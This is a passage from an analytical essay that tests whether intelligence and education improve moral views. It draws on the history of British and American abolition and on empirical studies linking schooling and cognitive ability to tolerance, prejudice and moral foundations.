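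Later historians rejected much of this. A historian reviewing Appiah's *The Honor Code* in The New York Review of Books says that Roger Anstey, Seymour Drescher and David Eltis completely undermined Williams's assumptions. The British slave system was expanding when Parliament banned the trade, and slave labour in the Americas was most valuable after the ban. Abolition was also expensive. The compensation alone came to 5% of Britain's GDP, and Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that the total cost was nearly 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years.

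Figueroa and Fouka think that economic change mattered in a different way, by giving power to people who already disliked slavery and had little to lose from ending it. They collected about 12,000 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 and found that more came from places that had industrialised more. Because industrial towns might have differed from other places all along, Figueroa and Fouka also used the locations of coal and fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. The places they identified this way also sent more petitions as industry expanded.

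Figueroa and Fouka also found that members of Parliament with industrial interests were more likely to take the antislavery side in the 1833 votes, even after accounting for members' education, religion and politics. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to slave ownership, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests and 7% of those with noble titles. But money alone doesn't explain the votes, because merchants would then have opposed abolition more than nobles did, and the evidence suggests they opposed it less. Industrialists also spoke more than other members about harm and fairness, and less about loyalty and authority, even when the subject wasn't slavery.

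This is good evidence that values mattered, but it doesn't show that people's values improved. Part of the change could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because people with antislavery values became richer and more influential.

### Old arguments and new honour

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah doubts that new arguments did much to cause these improvements. In *The Honor Code* he looks at how people gave up duelling, footbinding and Atlantic slavery. *How Moral Revolutions Happen (They Had A Nightmare)* (Holbo, 2013) quotes him as saying that the arguments against each practice were well known long before it ended, and were much the same as the ones we would give now. He thinks what changed was honour, meaning people's sense of what entitles them to respect.

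Footbinding is his best case. Chinese parents had crushed their daughters' feet for nearly a thousand years, although critics had called it cruel and emperors had tried to ban it. In the 1890s, after a humiliating defeat by Japan, the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing made China look more ridiculous to foreigners than footbinding. In one conservative rural area south of Beijing, 94% of women had bound feet in 1899, and by 1919 none did.

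Appiah points to several kinds of honour as causes of abolition. During the American Revolution, the British mocked slaveholders who demanded liberty, and the Americans replied that Britain was the world's greatest slave trader. Industrial towns later competed to send the earliest or largest antislavery petition. British workers came to feel that slavery was an insult to everyone who worked with their hands.

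The reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepts that honour mattered but thinks Appiah underrates argument. Kang appealed to pride, but he also made a new argument, that mothers with bound feet have weak children and that China therefore could not compete with other nations. The arguments against slavery were also less well known than Appiah suggests. Writers such as Montesquieu had attacked slavery, but few people had read their books, so we can't expect those arguments to have changed a country by then. Large numbers of people in Britain, France and America first encountered such attacks in the late eighteenth century, and the first antislavery societies soon followed.

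Appeals to honour also depend on moral argument. The Americans could embarrass Britain over the slave trade only because enough people already thought there was something wrong with it.

### Learned defences of slavery

Many of the most educated Americans turned against slavery, but many others wrote books defending it, which suggests that education by itself did not make people see that slavery was wrong. Tise, in *Proslavery* (2004), traces American proslavery thought to conservative New England rather than to the slaveholding South. He lists 275 proslavery clergymen from both North and South, including some of the best-educated people in the country. According to a summary by Ron Hale, they wrote almost half of all the defences of slavery published in America. The Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, in *Racism and the Legacy of Slavery* (2023), acknowledges that all four of its founding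 professors were deeply involved in slavery and in defending it.

Holbo expected ranting when he read a collection of southern defences of slavery from 1830 to 1860, but he found most of the writers mild and scholarly. They called slavery unfortunate but said that nobody had a workable plan for ending it, and that sudden abolition would ruin the South and cause more suffering than it prevented. They quoted a report on English coal mines, where boys of eight dragged loads on all fours, and asked whether slavery was any worse. They also argued that because the Bible permits slavery, anyone who calls it a sin claims to have higher standards than God.

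These arguments took learning and skill to write. They are good examples of motivated reasoning, in which people argue towards a conclusion they already favour. More debate did not simply weaken them. Alec Ryrie, in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (2015), describes how some Protestants attacked slavery more and more forcefully while others defended it in ever more idealistic terms.

Education did not determine whether a person opposed slavery. Princeton Theological Seminary's *The Report* says that leading professors there supported a plan to send black Americans to Africa, because they assumed the races could not live together in peace. Some of the seminary's graduates owned slaves, and many others became prominent abolitionists.

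### Anderson on power and resistance

Anderson's explanation is that power over others biases moral reasoning, and that argument alone rarely removes the bias. Slaveholders and abolitionists both accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of souls before God, but they disagreed about what these principles required, so appealing to them did not settle the dispute over slavery.

Even abolitionists had this bias. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who argued in 1781 that slavery violated human rights. But he wanted to wait several decades before freeing most slaves, because he feared the colonial economy would collapse. When he argued for women's rights, he wanted women to have them at once. Anderson concludes that he could accept a long delay for enslaved Africans but not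 for white women.

Anderson thinks that enslaved people did more than philosophers to correct moral errors about slavery, because their resistance was evidence against slaveholders' claims. Slaveholders said that slaves were happier than hired workers in the North, but slaves kept escaping to the North, and northern workers did not go south asking to be slaves. Slaves also broke tools, left plantations without permission, and killed and roasted their masters' pigs. Anderson regards each of these acts as a declaration that they did not accept the system. Mass resistance also made it hard for powerful people to carry on as usual, so they had to listen.

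Anderson's *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) compares what happened in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States when former slaves became free workers. White observers often judged the results unfairly, calling freed people lazy when they refused to work long hours on plantations, although many were growing food for their own families, as independent white farmers did. But because freed people could now argue and bargain over the terms of their work, they won more freedom than many white abolitionists had planned to give them, and partly corrected racist beliefs about what they could do.

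Anderson's evidence doesn't show that reasoning was useless. The point about escaping slaves is itself an argument, and a better one than most philosophers had produced. Enslaved people added information that nobody could have worked out by thinking alone. Her examples fit Pinker's condition that reasoners must be able to affect one another's lives, because resistance forced slaveholders to deal with people they had been able to ignore.

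### Britain and the United States

Anderson also uses the British movement as an example, but it fits her account less well. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Agnes Tam replies that most of the people who signed petitions and stopped buying sugar were white Britons, while the enslaved people were thousands of miles away. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano wrote and campaigned in Britain, but they were a small minority. Slave revolts occurred throughout history, so they alone can't explain why the breakthrough came between 1787 and 1807.

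Tam also argues that the British didn't need Anderson's cure for biased reasoning, because they already knew that slavery was wrong. American slaveholders argued that black people were unfit for freedom, but in Parliament, she says, defenders of the slave trade avoided moral questions and talked about commerce. On her account, Britons kept quiet because of a shared idea of national honour that rested on prosperity and property rights. Abolitionists succeeded by speaking as patriots and arguing that true British honour lay in freedom from arbitrary power. A 1772 court case helped them, because the public took it to mean that English law did not allow one person to own another.

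Tam is right about who took part, but she overstates how much the British already knew. She quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that the whole nation had once agreed on slavery and that even opponents of arbitrary power had never questioned its justice. British abolitionists also shared some of the errors she finds in America. According to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1807 that slaves were "as yet incapable" of freedom. Julia Jorati's *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* discusses a common argument that slavery itself had damaged enslaved people's minds. Abolitionists used this argument to deny that black people were naturally inferior, but others used it to oppose immediate abolition.

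The British and American campaigns against slavery suggest that argument works better on people who have less at stake. Most British petitioners owned no slaves and risked little more than higher sugar prices. In the American South, the people in power held much of their wealth in slaves, and slavery ended there only after decades of argument and a civil war.

Mass resistance by the victims can't be necessary for every moral improvement either. Animals can't organise a protest, yet Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it voted to free the slaves. People changed the law because of what they knew and felt about the animals.

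### Whose reasoning was it?

Reasoning probably played a large part in ending British slavery, mainly by spreading facts and exposing contradictions, with little new moral theory. The campaigners informed more people by publishing testimony about the slave ships, and asked how a country so proud of its freedom could allow such things. They also had to organise, and Anderson credits them with inventing the modern social movement, with its local committees, petitions and slogans.

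Highly educated people did some of this work. *Clarkson, Cambridge and the International Movement for Human Rights*, from The Memory Bank, describes Cambridge's importance to the antislavery movement. In 1785 the university held an essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a young graduate, entered mainly to win, but what he read horrified him, and he spent much of his life on the cause. He is a good example of someone who stepped onto Singer's escalator and could not get off.

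But Clarkson was unusual among the founders of the antislavery society that started the campaign in 1787. Nine of the twelve were Quakers, and the English universities did not give degrees to Quakers. Granville Sharp, who fought for fugitive slaves in the courts, had been apprenticed to a linen draper and taught himself law. Figueroa and Fouka found that major industrialists were the most active group after the Quakers. Nearly half of these industrialists came from lower-middle-class families, such as those of shopkeepers and craftsmen. Many of these people reasoned very well, but they had not spent unusually long in school. Their motives were often religious, and Hendrickson complains that Pinker says too little about the religious origins of the reforms he admires.

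Later generations also do not have to repeat the reasoning. Sauer argues that moral progress happens in institutions rather than in individual minds. A British child today grows up under laws that forbid slavery and among adults who condemn it, so the child will reject it without being any cleverer than a child in 1750.

The history therefore gives some support to the claim that knowledge improves morals, especially knowledge of what a practice does to its victims, but much less to the claim that intelligence or schooling does. Clarkson and the clergymen who defended slavery in the American South had broadly similar educations, but many of the clergymen depended on slaveholders for their living, which more years at university would not have changed.

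## What schooling does to moral views

In many democracies, people with more schooling are more tolerant of minorities and immigrants. *Revisiting the role of education in attitudes toward immigration*, which covers 15 European countries between 2002 and 2018, found that better educated people were more open to immigration and saw it as less of a cultural and economic threat. Patterns like this are the main support for premise 3, that educated people hold better moral views. MIDEM's *More educated more pro immigration* (2025), a policy paper from a migration research centre in Dresden, reports that because of such patterns, some scholars and policymakers recommend expanding education to reduce hostility to immigrants.

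Attitudes to immigration are an imperfect measure of morality. Someone may want fewer immigrants because housing is scarce, without thinking foreigners matter less than anyone else. But large surveys have included questions about immigration for decades, which is why much of the best research on schooling is about these attitudes.

### Why the survey gap is weak evidence

The gap could be a selection effect, meaning that it existed before anyone went to university. If 40 of 50 tolerant teenagers go to university, but only 10 of 50 others do, 80% of the graduates will be tolerant, compared with 20% of those who didn't go, even if university changes nobody's mind.

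Families are one likely source of selection. Donnaloja and Borkowska (2025), in *Parental Effect of Higher Education on Attitudes Towards Immigrants*, studied people aged 18 to 30 who were born in the UK. Those who had a parent with a degree tended to view immigrants more positively than equally educated people whose parents had no degree. The parents seem to have passed on their attitudes and made their children more likely to get degrees. The family's income and status made almost no difference.

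Schooling could also change people's views just by changing their circumstances. A lawyer is less likely than a warehouse worker to compete with new immigrants for a job, so she may have less to lose by being tolerant. Her degree would then have made her more tolerant, but only by giving her an advantage over other people. As Donnaloja and Borkowska point out, this advantage shrinks as more people get degrees, so sending everyone to university might not make a country more tolerant.

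### Comparing people with their younger selves

Researchers can deal with selection by following the same people through their education to see whether their views change. Lancee and Sarrasin (2015), in *Educated Preferences or Selection Effects*, did this with 4,339 Swiss citizens aged 13 to 30, using an annual survey from 1999 to 2011. Interviewers asked whether Switzerland should offer foreigners the same opportunities as Swiss citizens, or offer its citizens better ones. In 28% of the interviews, people wanted better opportunities for the Swiss.

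The odds that a university graduate would favour the Swiss were only 0.083 times the odds for someone with just a primary education. But when Lancee and Sarrasin compared people only with their own earlier answers, the ratio was 0.61, which was not statistically significant. For example, if 30% of people with a primary education favoured the Swiss, a ratio of 0.083 would mean that about 3% of graduates did, and a ratio of 0.61 would mean about 21%.

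Future graduates were already more tolerant in their teens. Lancee and Sarrasin conclude that differences in tolerance between educational groups come mostly from selection.

Their figures are compatible with a larger effect than this conclusion suggests. The 95% margin of error around 0.61 runs from about 0.35 to 1.05, so a degree might have cut the odds by almost two thirds or done nothing. The survey also recorded only completed qualifications, so a student who became more tolerant in her first year at university still counted as someone without a degree. This makes the effect of a degree look smaller than it was.

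When Lancee and Sarrasin looked separately at the effect of starting work, they found that getting a university degree halved the odds of favouring the Swiss, but those odds more than tripled when graduates got jobs. Once they were working, graduates seem to have lost much of whatever tolerance they had gained at university.

British results are a little more favourable to universities. *Does university make you more liberal* (Scott, 2022) also compared people with their earlier selves. The Welsh research institute WISERD, summarising Scott's research, reports that university made people less racially prejudiced and more socially liberal. Donnaloja and Borkowska say the effects in such studies are usually small.

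### Comparing siblings

Siblings usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood, so comparing them removes much of the influence of family background. Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, used British surveys from 1994 to 2020 to compare graduates with their siblings who had no degree. In the full sample, graduates scored 0.426 points higher than non-graduates on a 1-to-5 scale of support for equal gender roles. Controlling for people's backgrounds and earlier attitudes reduced the gap to 0.176, and comparing siblings reduced it to 0.051. On concern for the environment, graduates were 0.367 points ahead in the full sample but slightly behind their siblings without degrees.

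Sibling comparisons have weaknesses too. Whatever led one sibling but not the other to go to university may also have affected their views. Siblings influence each other, so if a graduate persuades her brother to adopt her new opinions, the gap between them shrinks even though university has changed both their views. Simon also controlled for people's occupations, so the results leave out any effect of graduates getting different jobs.

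The samples were also small, as Simon warns. The margin of error for the effect on gender roles runs from about −0.08 to 0.18, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the one Simon found before comparing siblings.

Both designs treat whatever children get from their parents as selection, but some of it may be an effect of the parents' own schooling. Donnaloja and Borkowska describe evidence from West Germany, which lengthened compulsory schooling after the war. Women who got more education because of the change had children who, as adults, worried less about immigration. A sibling comparison can't detect this effect, because siblings have the same mother.

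### When the law keeps pupils in school

When a government raises the school leaving age, it creates something close to an experiment. Britain raised the age from 14 to 15 in 1947, so pupils who had turned 14 just before the change could leave, while slightly younger ones had to stay. The two groups had similar families and grew up at the same time, so if their views differ decades later, the extra schooling is the likely reason.

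In *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes*, Cavaille and Marshall (2018) studied six reforms in Denmark, France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden that made students stay in secondary school for at least another year. An additional year made people less likely, later in life, to oppose immigration, to think it damaged their country's quality of life, or to feel close to far-right parties. In West Germany, an extra compulsory year reduced the probability of being very worried about immigration by about six percentage points, or a fifth.

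*Education and Partisanship* (Firoozi, 2025) uses voter records from Florida and California. In both states, children born just after a cutoff date start school a year later than children born just before it. Pupils can drop out once they reach a certain age, and those who started later have had less schooling by then. Firoozi compares 5 million voters born within ten weeks of a cutoff.

Most pupils finish high school anyway, so being born before the cutoff adds only about a fifth of a year of schooling on average. It reduces the share of people who later register as Republicans by about half a percentage point. A full year of schooling would therefore reduce it by 2 to 3 points, and the effect lasts until at least age 50. But children born just before the cutoff are also the youngest in their class, which might itself affect their politics. Party registration is also a poor measure of moral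 views, since people join parties for many reasons, including taxes.

Researchers can do something similar with university entrance. *Higher Education and Cultural Liberalism* compares Romanians who narrowly passed the exam that qualifies people for university with those who narrowly failed it. The two groups had almost the same results, but many more of those who passed went to university. The study found that attending university made people more liberal on cultural questions.

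### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that these studies cover different people and different years of schooling. Simon studied university degrees, and Lancee and Sarrasin's clearest results also concern university. The laws that Cavaille and Marshall studied affected teenagers who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could. An extra year of school may do more for those teenagers than a degree does for people who grew up with tolerant, educated parents. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Romanian study found an effect of university.

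The studies also measure people's views at different ages. Lancee and Sarrasin stopped at age 30, while the people in studies of school reforms were usually much older. Kratz (2025), in *Rising Educational Divides in Attitudes*, argues that this helps to explain the disagreement. In German surveys of 60,400 people between 1999 and 2020, people with low or medium education grew more worried about immigration from age 17, while highly educated people did so from around 40. The gap therefore widened mostly between those ages, and a study that stops at 30 would miss part of the widening. If Kratz is right, schooling may do more to keep people from becoming intolerant later than to make them tolerant as students.

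Schooling may not have caused the widening gap. Comparing people with their younger selves rules out explanations based on differences that stay the same throughout life, but not differences in how people would have changed with age anyway. Someone with rich parents, for example, might have stayed relaxed about immigration at 35 even without a degree. The Swiss results are also hard to reconcile with the German ones, because in Switzerland graduates became less tolerant when they started work, while people with the least education did not.

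Norway reverses the usual pattern, in which school reforms show that education improves views of immigrants but studies that follow the same people over time show no clear effect. Donnaloja and Borkowska note that Norway is the exception among the school reforms, because more schooling did not improve views there. *Does educational attainment matter for attitudes toward immigrants in Chile* reviews the second kind of study, in which researchers found an effect of education in Norway but no clear effect in Switzerland, Germany or the Netherlands.

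Schooling probably causes some of the gap between educational groups, but nobody can yet say how much. On gender roles, the difference Simon found between siblings is about an eighth of the difference in the full sample. Firoozi's estimate of schooling's effect on party in the United States is more than half of the overall association between the two. These figures concern different questions in different countries, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a survey gap is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

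### It depends on what schools teach

All this evidence comes from surveys in countries that were democracies at the time. Kratz says that Western schools have put more and more emphasis on tolerance over the past century, and that this may be why the gap between educational groups is larger in younger generations. Among Germans born between 1962 and 1974, highly educated people were about 15 percentage points less likely to be very worried about immigration at age 35. Among those born later, the gap was about 30 points. The larger gap could also be a selection effect, because as more people stay in education, those who leave early become a smaller and more unusual group.

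In *The Variable Effects of Education on Liberal Attitudes*, Weil (1985) compared how education was related to antisemitism in the United States, West Germany, France and Austria. The effect of education varied with the country's political system and its religious diversity. According to Kratz, Weil's work indicates that the gap between more and less educated people grows the longer a country has been a liberal democracy. Weil's evidence comes from opinion surveys, so it doesn't avoid the problem of selection, but it does show that graduates' advantage in tolerance varies between countries.

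People can also take much worse attitudes from school. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than Germans born before or after them. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the regime fell. One survey question, which they give in *Taught to hate*, was whether Jews were trying to exploit their status as victims for financial gain.

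Germans born earlier had also lived under the Nazis, but as adults, so the difference probably comes from what happened to people in childhood. Voigtländer and Voth think schooling was probably more effective than propaganda on the radio or in cinemas. They found that schooling worked best where prejudice already existed, with the largest increases among people born in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914.

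The effect of lessons is hard to separate from everything else that happened to these children, who also had to join the Hitler Youth. The study compares generations, so we can't use it to learn whether pupils who stayed in a Nazi school until 18 became more antisemitic than those who left at 14. But it does show that a modern school system, in a country with some of the world's best universities, could not be relied on to make children more tolerant.

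China provides a cleaner test of what teaching can do. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new high school textbooks explicitly to shape young people's political views. Provinces adopted them in different years, so students of the same age learned from different books depending on where they lived. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses this variation to compare students who had used the new books with students who had not, while accounting for differences between provinces and between years.

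Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum trusted government officials more, were more sceptical of free markets, and had different views on democracy. The evidence that they behaved differently was mixed. These students had some of the best exam results in China, so being good at schoolwork did not stop them from adopting the views the government wanted them to hold.

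Attitudes to homosexuality also depend on the wider society. In 2019, the sociologists Tony Zhang and Robert Brym compared 88 countries and found that education was more strongly associated with tolerance of homosexuality in those with more political freedom.

University's effect on economic views can change direction even within one country. WISERD reports that British graduates used to become more right-wing on economic questions. Simon, Devine and Furlong, in *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change?*, followed people in England and Wales between 2014 and 2024 and found that students moved slightly to the left. The studies used different data, which may explain part of the contrast. But if university changed students' economic views mainly by helping them reason their way to the correct answer, it would be odd for the shift to reverse direction within a few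 decades.

### Three ways schooling could change views

Schooling could improve people's moral views by teaching them to reason better. A pupil who has learned some statistics may notice that one burglary by an immigrant tells her very little about immigrants in general. Singer's and Pinker's accounts of moral progress depend on something like this.

School could also surround her with people who take tolerance for granted, so that she picks it up as she might an accent. In that case, she would pick up her school's dominant norms whether they were good or bad.

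A student may instead learn only which answers are respectable. An educated person may still think that foreigners should have fewer opportunities, but not say so to an interviewer because she knows it sounds bad.

The difference matters for the argument that smarter agents are more moral. If schooling changes moral views by improving reasoning, other ways of improving people's reasoning might improve their morals too. If it changes them by passing on norms, a brilliant pupil may only become very good at learning whatever her teachers believe. And if graduates have only learned what to say, their moral views differ less from other people's than surveys suggest, and premise 3 is partly mistaken.

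The German and Chinese cases are strong evidence that pupils absorb norms. They don't rule out that schooling sometimes improves reasoning, or that better reasoning sometimes affects moral views. A pupil could learn to reason better and still reach bad conclusions because her teachers lied to her about the facts.

Simon and colleagues tried to find out whether university in Britain changes students' views by improving their reasoning or by exposing them to the values of the people around them. They argue that better reasoning should have much the same effect whatever and wherever students study, while the effect of absorbing values should depend on students' surroundings. On economic questions, people who moved away from home changed their views more than people who did not, and so did people who lived in university towns. This fits the second explanation.

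Their results on social questions were more surprising. They expected the humanities and social sciences to have the largest liberalising effect, but students of science and other subjects changed more. This counts against the theory that left-wing humanities lecturers indoctrinate their students, although humanities students may have had less room to change because they were already more liberal when they arrived. Better reasoning also remains a possible cause of the shift, since some degrees may improve reasoning more than others, perhaps physics more than history.

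The American evidence is different. *College and the “Culture War”* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) looked at moral attitudes directly and found that studying the humanities, arts and social sciences had the most consistent effects on them. The effects depended on the politics of students' parents. For example, studying these subjects had no significant effect on moral relativism among students from liberal homes, or on moral progressivism among students from conservative homes. If students were simply learning to reason better, it is not obvious why their parents' politics should make such a difference.

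Other students may matter more than teachers. In Firoozi's survey of University of California applicants, those who went to elite colleges said other students had influenced their political views more than lecturers or parents had. People can be wrong about what influenced them, but other evidence also suggests that classmates matter more. The political views of lecturers at elite colleges did not predict that their students would come to share them. Firoozi also found that an extra year of high school had twice the effect on people born after 2002, for whom it meant more time in person with classmates just before the pandemic closed schools.

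### Testing the three routes

Researchers can use a list experiment to find out whether educated people are just giving respectable answers. They give half the respondents a list of three things, such as higher petrol taxes, and the other half the same list with immigration added. Respondents say how many they oppose but not which ones, so nobody has to admit to opposing immigration. If people with the short list oppose 1.1 things on average and people with the long list oppose 1.5, about 40% oppose immigration. Researchers can compare this with the share who say so when asked directly. In an American experiment published in 2010, Alexander Janus found that people were hiding opposition to immigration, and that graduates were especially likely to do so.

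Direct questions therefore probably exaggerate how tolerant graduates are, at least in the United States, but polite answers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Kratz accounted for whether an interviewer was present, since people may be less honest when someone is listening, and still found that the gap between educational groups widened with age. Firoozi's results are based on party registration, not on what people told interviewers.

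Better reasoning is harder to separate from absorbed norms, because ordinary schools teach both at once. Researchers could give randomly chosen pupils extra lessons in logic and statistics, with no moral or political content, and then ask them about questions that never came up in class. If those pupils became more tolerant, better reasoning would be the most likely cause. It would help to check whether they had also become better at spotting bad arguments for conclusions they liked, because a pupil who only finds fault with her opponents may be no more likely to notice her own mistakes.

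Another experiment would give pupils the same lessons but assign their classmates at random. If the pupils' views moved towards those of their classmates, whatever those views were, the pupils would be absorbing norms.

We can learn the most about what schooling does to moral views from societies whose schools teach something we are confident is wrong. If pupils who have to stay in school longer end up more tolerant than their teachers, they have probably learned to think for themselves. If they end up more committed to the official doctrine, schooling has taught them to accept it and made their moral views worse. Nazi Germany would be a good place to test this by comparing children who left school early with otherwise similar children who had to stay.

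## What cognitive ability does to moral judgement

According to Premise 3, people of higher cognitive ability also hold better moral views. In one respect this is easier to study than the effect of schooling, because researchers can test children before they form many political or moral opinions, so their later opinions can't have caused their scores.

### Bright children at 30

In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (2008), Ian Deary, David Batty and Catharine Gale used data on 7,070 people from a survey that has followed people born in Britain in 1970. At age 10, they defined words, said what groups of words had in common, repeated lists of digits and completed patterns. At 30, they gave their opinions on subjects such as race, working women and politics.

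People who rejected racism were also more likely to approve of women going out to work, to be socially liberal and to trust the democratic system. Deary and colleagues combined these opinions into one measure and found that it was strongly associated with test scores from twenty years earlier. Brighter children got better qualifications, but that explained only part of the association, and the jobs they went on to do explained none of it. The results were very similar for men and women.

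This is about the best evidence there is for premise 3, but trusting the political system isn't obviously a moral virtue, and the word "enlightened" in the title is accurate only if the views common among educated Britons in 2000 were the right ones. Bright children may also have had more liberal parents.

In most research, the correlation between cognitive ability and prejudice is modest, at about −0.2. If you picked two people at random, the one with the higher test score would be less prejudiced about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if ability and prejudice were unrelated.

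The association may also depend on college. *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer study in which brighter children again grew up to be more socially progressive, but mainly if they went to college, where they moved away from conventional views during their twenties. If ability improved people's views simply by making them better at reasoning, it should do the same for bright people who start work at 18. College may give bright students more to reason about, but the finding fits at least as well with the idea that they quickly learn what the people around them think.

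Carl (2017), in *Cognitive Ability and Socio-political Beliefs and Attitudes*, found that abler Americans were more socially liberal and also more in favour of free markets, so ability doesn't push people towards one political side. Some of the economic patterns changed direction near the top of the ability range. For example, Americans above roughly the 90th percentile were more favourable to welfare for the poor than those of merely high ability. So even within one country, a trend in the middle of the range doesn't always continue at the upper end.

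### Weaker endorsement of every value

Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates asked people directly about their moral values in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (2025). Their questionnaire was based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to a few basic intuitions. It covered six: care for those who suffer, equality, proportionality (people should get what they earn), loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. Psychologists call care and equality "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and the other four "binding" because they hold groups together.

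Zakharin and Bates compared four models, as Dolan (2025) explains in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*. In the first, cognitive ability is unrelated to moral values. In the second, more able people endorse all six values more strongly. In the third, they endorse care and equality more strongly and the binding values less. Deary's results would lead you to expect this third pattern, and Reynolds et al. (2020) had proposed something similar in *Bound Together for God and Country*, that people who seldom question their intuitions tend to endorse the binding values but not the individualizing ones. In the fourth, which Zakharin and Bates call the "morality suppression model", more able people endorse all six values less.

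Zakharin and Bates ran two studies in the UK. In the first, 802 people filled in the questionnaire, and 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, 857 people completed the questionnaire and the tests in one session, and Zakharin and Bates published their hypotheses in advance. The fourth model fit the data best in both studies. People who scored higher on the tests gave lower ratings to all six values, including care and equality. The associations were modest and were the same for men and women.

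If abler people really care less about suffering, that is evidence against premise 3. But the result could have other explanations. In *Are Smart People Less Racist?* (2016), the sociologist Geoffrey Wodtke noticed that abler Americans tended to choose answers near the middle of a scale, while less able people chose answers nearer both ends. If abler people avoid "strongly agree", they will score lower on average on every value that most people endorse, such as compassion, even if they care just as much.

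Someone can also give lower ratings without changing their priorities. Suppose Ann rates care 5 and authority 4, and Beth rates care 4 and authority 2. Beth endorses both values less than Ann does, but when the two conflict, she may be more likely than Ann to side with the person who is suffering. This might help explain the contrary result of a study of more than 15,000 Australians. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports that people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to endorse benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and less likely to value tradition and conformity. The two studies used different questionnaires, so it is hard to say which is the better guide.

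A third possibility is that abler people moralise less because they are more selective about what they count as morally wrong. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, gave Americans three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. They also asked whether various acts would still be wrong in a society that accepted them. People who did well on the puzzles were less likely to say that it would still be wrong to wear pyjamas to work, or for an adult brother and sister to kiss in private. They were no more lenient than others about selling fake concert tickets.

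So weaker endorsement of purity or authority may only mean condemning fewer harmless things, which Buchanan and Powell would count as moral progress. But that doesn't explain the lower ratings for care. Royzman and colleagues contrast their view with another, that everybody first feels an act is wrong and reflective people then moderate the feeling. On that other view, there is no obvious reason why reflective people wouldn't also moderate their feelings about theft or cruelty, and the British results seem to fit it better.

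These studies measured how strongly people agreed with moral statements, not how they behaved. Someone who "agrees" that suffering matters may help a stranger as readily as someone who "strongly agrees".

### Which groups people dislike

Studies of cognitive ability and prejudice have mostly covered prejudice against groups such as ethnic minorities and gay people. In *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*, Brandt and Crawford (2016) examined a longer and more varied list of groups. They used a representative sample of 5,914 Americans and measured cognitive ability with a vocabulary test.

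Brandt and Crawford found the usual link between lower cognitive ability and more prejudice when the targets were groups seen as liberal or unconventional, whose members have little choice about belonging. People of higher ability were more prejudiced against groups seen as conservative and conventional, whose members can choose to leave. Pacific Standard's *Trump Supporters Are Prejudiced—and So Are You* lists the groups that abler people disliked more: Christian fundamentalists, big business, Christians in general, the Tea Party (a conservative protest movement) and the military. Overall, people of higher and lower ability were about equally biased, but against different groups. Brandt told Medical Xpress, in *Cognitive ability varies, but prejudice is universal* (2016), that "very few people are immune to expressing prejudice," especially against people they disagree with.

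These results depend heavily on which groups researchers choose to ask about. A survey of attitudes toward only soldiers, business executives and churchgoers would have found that more intelligent people were more prejudiced.

A defender of premise 3 can fairly reply that the two kinds of dislike aren't morally equal. People don't choose their ethnicity, but they do choose to join the Tea Party, and disliking a movement for what it stands for may be reasonable. We can call the two groups "equally biased" only if we count every dislike the same. But the reply doesn't justify all of the dislike. Most Christians were born into Christian families, and someone who is cold towards all Christians is judging many people by their label. The reply also needs a view about which groups deserve dislike, and we can't get that from the test scores.

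### Equality in principle and in practice

Wodtke looked at white Americans' views on race between 1972 and 2010. Like Brandt and Crawford, he measured ability with a vocabulary test. It had ten words, and he divided people into three groups by score.

| | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say black people are lazy | 45.7% | 38.8% | 28.8% |
| Say white people have no right to segregate neighbourhoods | 63.1% | 75.5% | 84.9% |
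| Support laws against discrimination in housing | 48.2% | 53.5% | 55.4% |
| Support busing pupils to integrate schools | 27.0% | 20.1% | 22.4% |
| Support racial preferences in hiring | 15.2% | 8.2% | 13.1% |

More able people were less prejudiced and more likely to favour equality in principle, even after Wodtke accounted for their own schooling, their parents' education and other background factors. People who got about two more words right were 4 or 5 percentage points less likely to give a prejudiced answer. But more able people were generally no more likely to support policies that would bring about equality. Their slightly higher support for housing laws shrank to a difference of less than one percentage point, and they supported busing and hiring policies less than people in the lowest-ability group did.

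Wodtke contrasts two theories. According to the "enlightenment" theory, ability makes people more tolerant because prejudice comes from ignorance and rigid thinking. According to the "ideological refinement" theory, clever members of a dominant group understand their interests better and defend them more skilfully. They avoid insults and praise equality because doing so requires little sacrifice, but they resist changes that would disadvantage them.

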